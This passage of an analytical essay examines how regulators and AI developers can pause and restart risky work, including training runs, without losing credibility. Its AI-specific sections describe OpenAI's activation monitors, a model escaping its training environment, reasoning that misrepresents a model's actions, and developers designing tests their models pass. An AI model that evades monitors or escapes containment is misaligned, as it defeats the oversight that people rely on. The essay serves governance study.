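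All these corrections reduce false alarms by requiring stronger evidence, so they also delay the response to a real danger. That delay is often acceptable when testing whether a drug works. For testing whether it harms people, Ciolino and colleagues recommend weighing the harm against the benefit, and say no single ratio suits every trial. They also want an independent board to treat the statistical limits as guidelines rather than binding rules. An AI company that copied the O'Brien-Fleming limits would require almost overwhelming evidence at first, which could defeat the purpose of acting early.

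Repeated testing can also produce misses. Extra tests add false alarms if any alarming result starts a pause, but if any reassuring result can end a pause, they make it more likely that a dangerous model will get through. A model with a 5% chance of wrongly passing each of ten independent tests has about a 40% chance of passing at least one. Deciding beforehand how many tests to run and how to combine the results protects against both errors.

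Methods from clinical trials don't transfer neatly to AI. *Robust Alpha Spending for Unstable Data*, which deals with drug and vaccine monitoring, points out that these methods assume the data from earlier tests stay the same. A company that retrains a model between tests changes what it is testing, so last month's reassuring result may be weak evidence about this month's model.

### What nobody has measured for AI

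An AI company can estimate *C*, since it knows roughly what a month's delay would cost it, though the cost to its customers is harder to work out. The other quantities are mostly guesses. "We cannot rule it out" doesn't give a value for *p*. *L* could be anything from a break-in at one company to human extinction.

The evidence about *K* is indirect. *Crying wolf* (2024) reports ten studies with 5,342 participants, including AI researchers, in which people were reluctant to warn about unlikely but very large risks because they feared blame if they were wrong. They were more reluctant when they would be alone in warning and the risk was speculative. Both conditions apply to a company that pauses before its rivals do. The results show that warners expect a penalty, but not how large it is or whether anyone would ignore the next warning.

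A very large *L* seems to make *K* irrelevant. If *L* is 20,000 instead of 20, and *C* and *K* are still 1 and 3, the threshold without *M* is 4/20,003, or about one in 5,000. Hardly any developer could show that a powerful new model was that safe, so under the formula, stopping would nearly always be the better choice, with or without *K*.

I don't think this settles the matter, because *K* probably doesn't stay at 3. It stood for a 15-point drop in the chance that people would respond to a later danger of the same size. If a false alarm weakens the response to a later catastrophe that would also cost 20,000, *K* is 3,000 and the threshold is 3,001/23,000, or about 13%. If it weakens only the response to lesser dangers, the threshold is about 0.02%. Nobody has yet measured whether a false alarm about AI has either effect.

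## Rules for lifting an intervention without losing authority

Interveners can try to reduce the credibility they lose from a false alarm by deciding beforehand how an intervention will end, even if they can't measure the loss. Economists who study cartels and central banks have explained why people might keep believing in a rule that lets interventions end.

### Punishments that end on schedule

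Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, asked how a cartel can hold together when its members can't see each other's output. Each firm agrees to limit its output to keep the price high. It sees only the market price, which falls when another firm cheats or when customers buy less. The firms therefore agree on a trigger price. If the market price drops below it, they all compete normally for a fixed time, at lower profits, and then go back to limiting output.

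In this model no firm ever cheats, and every firm can work that out. All the price wars are false alarms caused by weak demand, but the firms have to go through with them anyway. If they forgave a low price whenever they felt sure that nobody had cheated, cheating would become profitable. The price wars therefore hold the cartel together, even though they make it seem to keep collapsing. In an example based roughly on the American railway cartel of the 1880s, the price falls below the trigger in 2.5% of normal weeks, which leads to a ten-week price war about once a year.

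The reasoning carries over to a regulator who can't see how well an owner maintains a plant. Suppose the owner earns 10 a week with proper maintenance and 12 without it. A gas sensor gives an alarming reading in 2% of weeks at a well-maintained plant and 10% at a neglected one. After each alarming reading, the regulator closes the plant for *n* weeks. Over the long run, the owner's average weekly earnings are:

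with maintenance: 10 / (1 + 0.02*n*)

without maintenance: 12 / (1 + 0.1*n*)

| Length of each closure | Earnings with maintenance | Earnings without |
|---|---|---|
| No closure | 10.0 | 12.0 |
| 2 weeks | 9.6 | 10.0 |
| 3 weeks | 9.4 | 9.2 |
| 10 weeks | 8.3 | 6.0 |

A three-week closure is long enough to make maintenance worthwhile, and a longer one only loses more production. Once every owner maintains the plant, every closure is a false alarm, but if the regulator skipped any, neglect would become profitable again. Reopening after three weeks doesn't weaken the regulator's authority, because the owners' incentive comes from the certainty of the closure, whatever anyone finds during it.

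A regulator finds it harder than a cartel does to follow through. During a price war, no firm gains by holding back while the others compete, so each has reason to continue. A regulator who feels sure that a reading was a fluke would rather let the plant run, and so needs a rule that removes the choice. A fixed closure term works as a deterrent, but it does nothing about a leak that is still there after three weeks. A closure meant to protect people from a present danger has to depend on what inspectors find.

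### An exit with a price

Removing all choice causes problems when something unforeseen happens. *Optimal Commitment in Monetary Policy* (Lohmann, 1992) addresses this problem. A government can make a promise of low inflation believable by appointing a central banker who dislikes inflation more than most people do, but that banker will do too little to help when the economy suffers a severe shock. In Lohmann's model, the government can still dismiss the banker, although doing so harms the government. The banker can therefore ignore complaints after a small shock, but does more to help the economy after an extreme one, when the government would otherwise be willing to dismiss them.

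Suppose a minister can overrule a factory closure only by defending the reversal in parliament, which does the minister 8 units of harm. In an ordinary month, complaints about the closure do the minister 3 units of harm, so the factory stays shut. If the closure causes a national shortage of a medicine, the harm rises to 20 and the minister reopens the factory. If overruling did the minister no harm, any complaint would be enough to reopen the factory, while if it did 50 units, the factory would stay shut through the shortage.

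An escape clause therefore works better than a rigid promise when emergencies occur and the penalty for using it is large enough to outweigh ordinary pressure but smaller than the harm of an emergency. It works badly if a company can make an ordinary month as unpleasant for the minister as a shortage. It also fails if there is an easier way out, as there was when Anthropic rewrote its policy in 2026 instead of invoking the escape clause.

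### Publishing the way out with the trigger

American drug regulators routinely stop and restart research. A company or university that wants to test a new drug in people must apply to the FDA and wait 30 days. If the agency thinks the trial would be unsafe, or can't tell, it imposes a clinical hold. It then sends a letter listing every reason for the hold and the information the applicant must provide to lift it.

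In the year to September 2013, the FDA's main drug centre received 1,410 first-time applications and put 125 of them, or 8.9%, on hold within the 30 days. Their fate over the next year was:

| Applications put on hold | Number | Hold lifted within a year |
|---|---|---|
| For rare diseases | 25 | 19 (76%) |
| For other diseases | 100 | 45 (45%) |
| All | 125 | 64 (51%) |

The median time to lifting, among holds that the FDA lifted, was 111 days. The shortest took 32 days and the longest 341.

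Most of these reversals followed a fix, often to paperwork. Drug quality problems contributed to 60 of the 125 holds, and the most common was a missing certificate showing what a batch contained. Clinical concerns contributed to 67, but in 62 of those the concern was a gap in the plan for protecting patients, not harm already seen in people.

The FDA does not appear to have lost any authority by lifting half of its holds within a year. But the law forbids starting a trial during a hold, so applicants would comply even if they thought the agency's reasons were poor, and nobody seems to have measured what they thought. A hold with clear criteria need not become a formality, since nearly half of the applicants hadn't met the criteria a year later.

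European aviation authorities had no such criteria in April 2010, when ash from the Icelandic volcano Eyjafjallajökull drifted over the continent. International guidance was for pilots to avoid ash altogether, because ash had stopped all four engines of a British Airways jumbo jet over Indonesia in 1982. Nobody had agreed on a concentration that was safe to fly through. Authorities closed most of northern Europe's airspace, and airlines cancelled about 100,000 flights in under a week, losing roughly $1.7 billion.

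The volcano was still erupting when the airspace reopened. After talks with engine makers, Britain's Civil Aviation Authority announced on April 20 that aircraft could fly through up to 2 milligrams of ash per cubic metre. In May it allowed short flights through up to 4 milligrams. Airlines had been sending up test flights and complaining publicly about the closure, so people could reasonably see the new limit as an overdue scientific correction or as giving in to the airlines. It was probably both. The engine makers' advice was real evidence, but the authorities could have asked for it years earlier and did so only when the closure had become very expensive. Researchers in Iceland and Denmark later found that the early ash was sharp enough to endanger aircraft, which supports the original decision to close the airspace.

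Regulators had changed the ash limits in the middle of a crisis, apparently under pressure, but the authorities were still able to enforce the new limits a year later, when another Icelandic volcano, Grímsvötn, erupted in May 2011. Ryanair disputed the danger and flew an aircraft over Scotland to prove its point, but the authorities kept their restrictions. Airlines cancelled only about 900 flights, though this wasn't all due to the new limits, since Grímsvötn's ash was coarser and fell sooner.

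AI companies are mostly closer to the ash authorities than to the FDA. When OpenAI halted training in September 2026, it made resuming conditional on its own confidence in additional safeguards. A usable criterion would be a test, such as an outside team failing to break out of the training environment in a set number of attempts. Writing one is hard when nobody understands the danger well, and a bad criterion can keep a harmless system shut down or let a dangerous one restart. An intervener that can't yet write a good criterion could at least publish a date for announcing one.

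### Smaller steps

An intervener who begins with a small restriction has less to reverse. In *Deployment corrections*, O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023) applied this idea to AI models that turn out to be dangerous after release. Their plan covers preparation, monitoring, carrying out the correction, and recovery. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) summarises the corrections a developer can make: restrict particular users, limit how often people use the model, remove a capability, forbid certain uses, or shut the model down. The developer can combine these and should set thresholds for them in advance.

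Drug regulators can similarly limit an intervention. In a partial clinical hold, the FDA stops one trial or part of a trial and lets the rest continue. The agency would have had less to reverse if its July 2025 request over Elevidys had covered only patients who couldn't walk. But it would then have left the others exposed while it investigated the boy's death in Brazil, before it knew that the treatment was not to blame.

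The June order against Fable covered only foreign nationals, but Anthropic couldn't tell which users were foreign nationals. A developer can apply a narrow restriction only if it has already built the means to do so. Restrictions can also be lifted gradually, as happened in this case, when more than 100 American organisations got Mythos back four days before the controls ended.

One argument against small steps is theoretical. *Green Porter model and APS1986* (2010), a blog post on the cartel literature, quotes the economist David Pearce's explanation that milder punishments applied to a wider range of signals are generally less efficient. If a regulator reacts to every slightly worrying reading, most of its reactions will fall on careful owners, because such readings are common at their plants too. Reserving a heavy punishment for the readings that most strongly indicate carelessness better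 distinguishes careless owners from careful ones.

Pearce was considering punishment, though, and a safety restriction also limits the damage while people find out what is wrong. Small steps suit a danger that is uncertain and still developing. They work less well as deterrence, and they bring back the problem of Schelling's wading child, because a company that has negotiated a usage limit in place of a shutdown can then negotiate to loosen the limit.

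### Stops that expire

American stock exchanges stop and restart trading under rules that traders know in advance. If the S&P 500 share index falls 7% below the previous day's close, a "circuit breaker" halts all trading for 15 minutes. A 13% fall brings another 15-minute halt, and a 20% fall ends trading for the day. Each of the 15-minute halts can happen only once a day. Because the rules set when trading resumes, nobody has to decide to reopen the market or declare that the danger has passed.

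The index fell by 7% on four days in March 2020, as COVID-19 spread:

| Date | Time of the halt | Index at the close |
|---|---|---|
| March 9 | 9:34am | Down 7.6% |
| March 12 | 9:35am | Down 9.5% |
| March 16 | 9:30am, one second after opening | Down 12% |
| March 18 | 12:56pm | Down 5.2% |

On three of the four days, prices ended lower than when trading stopped. The exchanges had promised only a pause. If they had promised to stop the fall, the lower prices would have embarrassed them. *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021) concluded that the halts had worked as intended and seemed to have calmed trading without doing harm. The group was largely judging its own system, because its members were exchanges, their self-regulatory body and advisers from large trading and investment firms.

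Other research on the four halts is somewhat favourable. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* found that prices swung more just after trading resumed, but that people bought more of the shares that had fallen hardest. Findings on what happens before a halt conflict. Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, describe a "magnet effect", in which traders who fear being locked in sell early and push the market towards the threshold. Their model predicts this, and they report supporting data. *Circuit breakers and market quality*, published by the exchanges' industry body, found instead that traders held back just before the March 2020 halts.

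China's stock market circuit breaker fared much worse. From January 2016, a 5% fall in a leading index stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% fall closed the markets for the day. Both happened on January 4, the first trading day of the year, and again on January 7, when the markets closed within half an hour of opening. The regulator suspended the rule that night, saying the harm currently outweighed the benefit, according to The Himalayan Times' *CSRC calls off circuit breakers* (2016).

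Critics blamed the narrow gap between China's thresholds, a plausible but disputed explanation. After the first halt, traders knew that a further fall of two percentage points would shut them out until the next day, whereas the first two American thresholds are six points apart. But *Do Circuit Breakers Impede Trading Behavior?*, which used intraday prices, found no magnet effect between the two Chinese thresholds.

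The American rule also once stopped trading too easily, when it closed the New York market early in October 1997 after a fall of about 7%. The exchanges had set the thresholds in index points, which amount to a smaller percentage fall as share prices rise. The next year they kept the rule but switched to percentages. They have changed the percentages since, and in 2021 the working group cited the experience with low triggers when it rejected a 5% threshold. An intervener can apparently recover from a badly set threshold by correcting it in public. China's regulator abandoned the whole rule in its first week, so traders never learned whether a corrected version would have worked.

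If the magnet effect exists, AI rules could also produce it. A developer who expects the next test to trigger a pause has a reason to release the model before running the test. Fixed testing dates would make this harder.

A 15-minute halt gives traders time to place new orders, but an investigation of a dangerous factory or AI model can take months. An order lasting that long might need renewing every month. If the danger remains and pressure has a 10% chance of blocking each renewal, the order has only a 28% chance of lasting through twelve renewals (0.9¹²). The intervener could keep the monthly review but let the order continue unless somebody shows that the danger has passed. Clinical holds are similar, since they last until the FDA is satisfied.

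### OpenAI's thirty minutes

OpenAI's rule of August 2026 also puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue. While a powerful model is training or being tested with tools, small detectors check its internal activity each time it produces a piece of text. They pass anything suspicious to larger automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and any reasoning it has written down. If the investigators find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams, who have 30 minutes to establish conclusively that the alarm is false. If they can't, they have to pause the run.

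As an invented example, suppose the monitors raise 100 such alerts in a year, 10 of them real, and staff clear 60 of the 90 false ones in time. They then pause work 40 times, and 30 of those pauses, or 75%, are false alarms. That would be a terrible record for a government shutting down products, but pausing one training run for an afternoon causes little disruption and gets no press coverage.

The staff who answer these alarms are the most likely to stop believing them. After 90 false alerts in a year, they may start to dismiss them carelessly, like the airport employees who stopped checking whether a fire alarm was real. The 30-minute limit adds to the temptation, because dismissing an alert quickly avoids a pause. Checking a random sample of dismissed alerts would show whether staff were doing this.

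The monitors can also miss things. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) points out that a model's written reasoning doesn't always reflect what it is doing. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, told the magazine that the company knew of this risk and had designed its training to reduce it.

OpenAI's announcement gives a condition for pausing but none for restarting. If the company published the standard it used to clear suspended tasks after the break-in at Hugging Face, staff would know how a 30-minute pause ends, and outsiders could judge whether the pause had ended too soon.

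### Making it harder to restart than to stop

Interveners can avoid repeatedly imposing and lifting a restriction by lifting it at a lower level of danger than the level at which they impose it. A thermostat similarly leaves a gap between the temperatures at which it switches the heating on and off, so that the boiler doesn't keep starting and stopping.

Suppose a regulator restricts a product whenever its estimated risk is above 10% and lifts the restriction whenever the estimate is below 10%. The true risk stays at exactly 10%, but each month's estimate is equally likely to be a little too high or a little too low. The public then sees the regulator reverse its decision about every other month, solely because of measurement error. Lifting the restriction only when the estimate is below 5% would prevent most of these reversals.

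In *Coordinated pausing* (2023), Alaga and Schuett suggest that the safety threshold for resuming work on an AI model might be stricter than the danger threshold for pausing it. Under their five-step proposal, developers test advanced models for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer pauses work on it and on similar models. Other developers hear about the failure and pause similar work too. The model's developer then investigates and adds safeguards. Work resumes only when the model meets the safety threshold, which might require passing harder and more varied tests than the ones it failed.

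A stricter standard for restarting also makes sense after a failure because the failure is evidence that the developer's methods missed something. OpenAI restarted its largest run in August 2026 and had another escape within about three weeks, which suggests its standard was too low.

A gap between the risk level that triggers a restriction and the lower level that lifts it is unfair to some companies. A product whose estimated risk has fallen from 12% to 7% stays restricted, while a rival's product at 9% was never restricted. The first company will complain, with some justification, that the regulator is punishing it for the past. The wider the gap, the stronger the complaint, so the regulator should make the gap no wider than the uncertainty in its measurements requires.

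### A second opinion

Somebody other than the intervener can confirm that the danger has passed. In the Fonterra case, two American laboratories overturned the finding of botulism, and their result was easier to believe than a second test by the company would have been. Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of their plan, which mainly differ in who runs the tests and who may end the pause:

| Version | Who decides when work resumes |
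|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Each developer |
| A contract between developers | The developers together |
| One auditor for all developers | The auditor |
| A legal requirement | A regulator, advised by the auditor |

They think the single auditor offers the best combination of value and feasibility for now, and that governments should eventually require pausing by law. They also point out that a company testing its own models may, intentionally or not, design tests that keep the models below the danger threshold. Keeping some tests secret from developers would make this harder.

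A second opinion helps only if it is independent. Suppose a test wrongly clears 10% of dangerous models. If two testers make unrelated mistakes and both have to clear a model, only 1% of dangerous models get through. If they use the same data and methods, the figure could stay close to 10%. Requiring both approvals also holds back more harmless models. If each tester independently rejects 20% of them, the pair rejects 36%.

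Companies may refuse to give one auditor so much power over their income. Competitors could also misuse the arrangement, since a developer that has fallen behind might want a pause to catch up, and a leading one might trigger a pause dishonestly to hold the others back. A joint pause may also be illegal in the United States. Lawfare explains that a court could treat it as an agreement to restrict output, which antitrust law forbids outright, though the risk depends on how firmly the companies commit to it.

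Leading AI companies have agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of December 2026, and these auditors could do part of this job. But each company will apparently hire its own, and Alaga and Schuett warn that separate auditors running different tests will find it hard to agree on a common threshold. Nothing announced so far gives the auditors power to keep a pause in force.

### Explaining every reversal

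In the earlier inspector example, residents who knew the wiring had been repaired believed the next warning more, while those who assumed a false alarm believed it less. A useful public account of the reversal would state what evidence led to the intervention, what has changed since, who checked the change, and what would bring the restriction back. General reassurance is probably not enough, since students in the salt experiment responded to the probability of frost but not to a general explanation.

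Anthropic's account of how Fable returned has some of the qualities a credible explanation needs. The company named the models it had used for comparison and said how often its new classifier blocked the reported technique. It also admitted that the classifier interrupted harmless work more often, and an admission against its own interest makes the rest of the account easier to believe. But Anthropic was the target of the order, and the government, whose credibility was at stake, published no comparable explanation. Even a rating on the proposed severity scale for bypasses would have helped.

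Some interveners can't freely explain their decisions. Confidentiality rules prevent the FDA from discussing individual clinical holds, so the public usually learns about one from the company's press release. An AI developer that describes a security hole in detail may help somebody exploit it. A short delay before publishing the details, or a summary by an outside reviewer who has read everything, would reduce that problem.

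Interveners also have to explain embarrassing reversals, or people will learn to take silence as a sign that the intervener reversed under pressure. That inference would be fair if the intervener always explained the flattering reversals. A rule requiring an explanation within, say, 14 days of every reversal would remove the option of staying silent. It would have barred OpenAI from waiting from October 1 to October 23 to reveal that it had resumed training.

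### Saying how many false alarms to expect

An intervener can announce in advance that most of its interventions will turn out to be unnecessary. Suppose a regulator says that about three in four of its pauses will be false alarms, because it is acting early against a very large danger. If that estimate is right, there is a 42% chance that three pauses in a row will all be false alarms, so such a run would be little reason to distrust the regulator. The chance of ten in a row is only 6%, so that would be a good reason to review the threshold for pausing.

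Anthropic told users that it had given Fable's oversensitive classifiers a much larger "safety margin" than in earlier models. It gave no number, so users could not tell whether the classifiers were blocking more than the company had intended.

Alaga and Schuett worry that pauses could make people take later warnings about AI less seriously. They think this may have happened after a 2023 open letter called for a halt to large AI experiments. Sceptics compared the letter's warnings with what existing models could do. Alaga and Schuett reply that the warnings may still have been justified, because people need to prepare for the next generation of models. An intervener could defend that reply more easily if it had said in advance what share of its alarms it expected to be false.

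Promising a maximum number of false alarms can do harm if staff treat it as a quota. An agency that has promised no more than three a year, and has already had three by September, has a strong reason to ignore a warning in October. It should therefore state an expected rate over many years, and exceeding that rate should prompt a review rather than prevent further warnings. The count is also uncertain, because an intervention that prevented harm may look like a false alarm. For very rare interventions the number means little, because too few occur in a lifetime to check it.

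### Whether easy lifting invites pressure

One could object that companies will push harder against an order if they know it can end. In the earlier example of the closed factory, reopening was worth 10 to the company and lobbying cost 3, so lobbying became worthwhile once the company doubted the regulator's resolve.

Suppose the regulator publishes a lifting criterion that the company can meet by spending 2 on repairs. Repairs then bring a guaranteed gain of 10, leaving 8 after their cost. Lobbying, which is worth about 5 against a regulator with a doubtful reputation, leaves only about 2, so the company chooses repairs. Making an order easy to lift therefore reduces pressure on the regulator when lifting it depends on repairs, but increases pressure when it depends on an official's discretion.

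The objection is much stronger when meeting the criterion is very expensive or impossible. If repairs cost 50, the company won't make them, and its best option may be to attack the criterion. Airlines couldn't clear the sky of ash, so they argued about how much ash was safe. Anthropic similarly saw no plausible way to meet some security requirements in time, and it removed them from its unilateral commitments. An independent body with sole power to change the criterion would be harder to pressure, especially if changes applied only to later interventions. But in 2010 that restriction would have kept European aircraft on the ground after engine makers had agreed that many of them could fly, so the rule would need an escape clause with a penalty for using it, of the kind that Lohmann described.

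Interveners can also reduce a company's gain from getting an order lifted early. Alaga and Schuett advise AI developers to plan for pauses by having other work ready for idle computers and by not promising release dates. If such planning cuts the gain from an early restart from 10 to 6, lobbying that costs 3 is worthwhile only if its chance of success exceeds 50%, rather than 30%. If rival companies paused together, the gain would shrink further because none would fall behind the others.

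*What about AI slowdowns instead of pauses?*, a post on an online forum, proposes that all developers, including Chinese ones, delay their releases by one or two weeks each quarter. This would avoid most decisions about when to lift an intervention. Because the delays are scheduled, none can be a false alarm, and ending one reveals nothing about the danger or the developers' resolve. But developers can't use a fixed schedule to respond to a dangerous model that appears the week after a delay ends. They would still need a trigger for pausing in that case, and somebody with the authority to decide when to end the pause.
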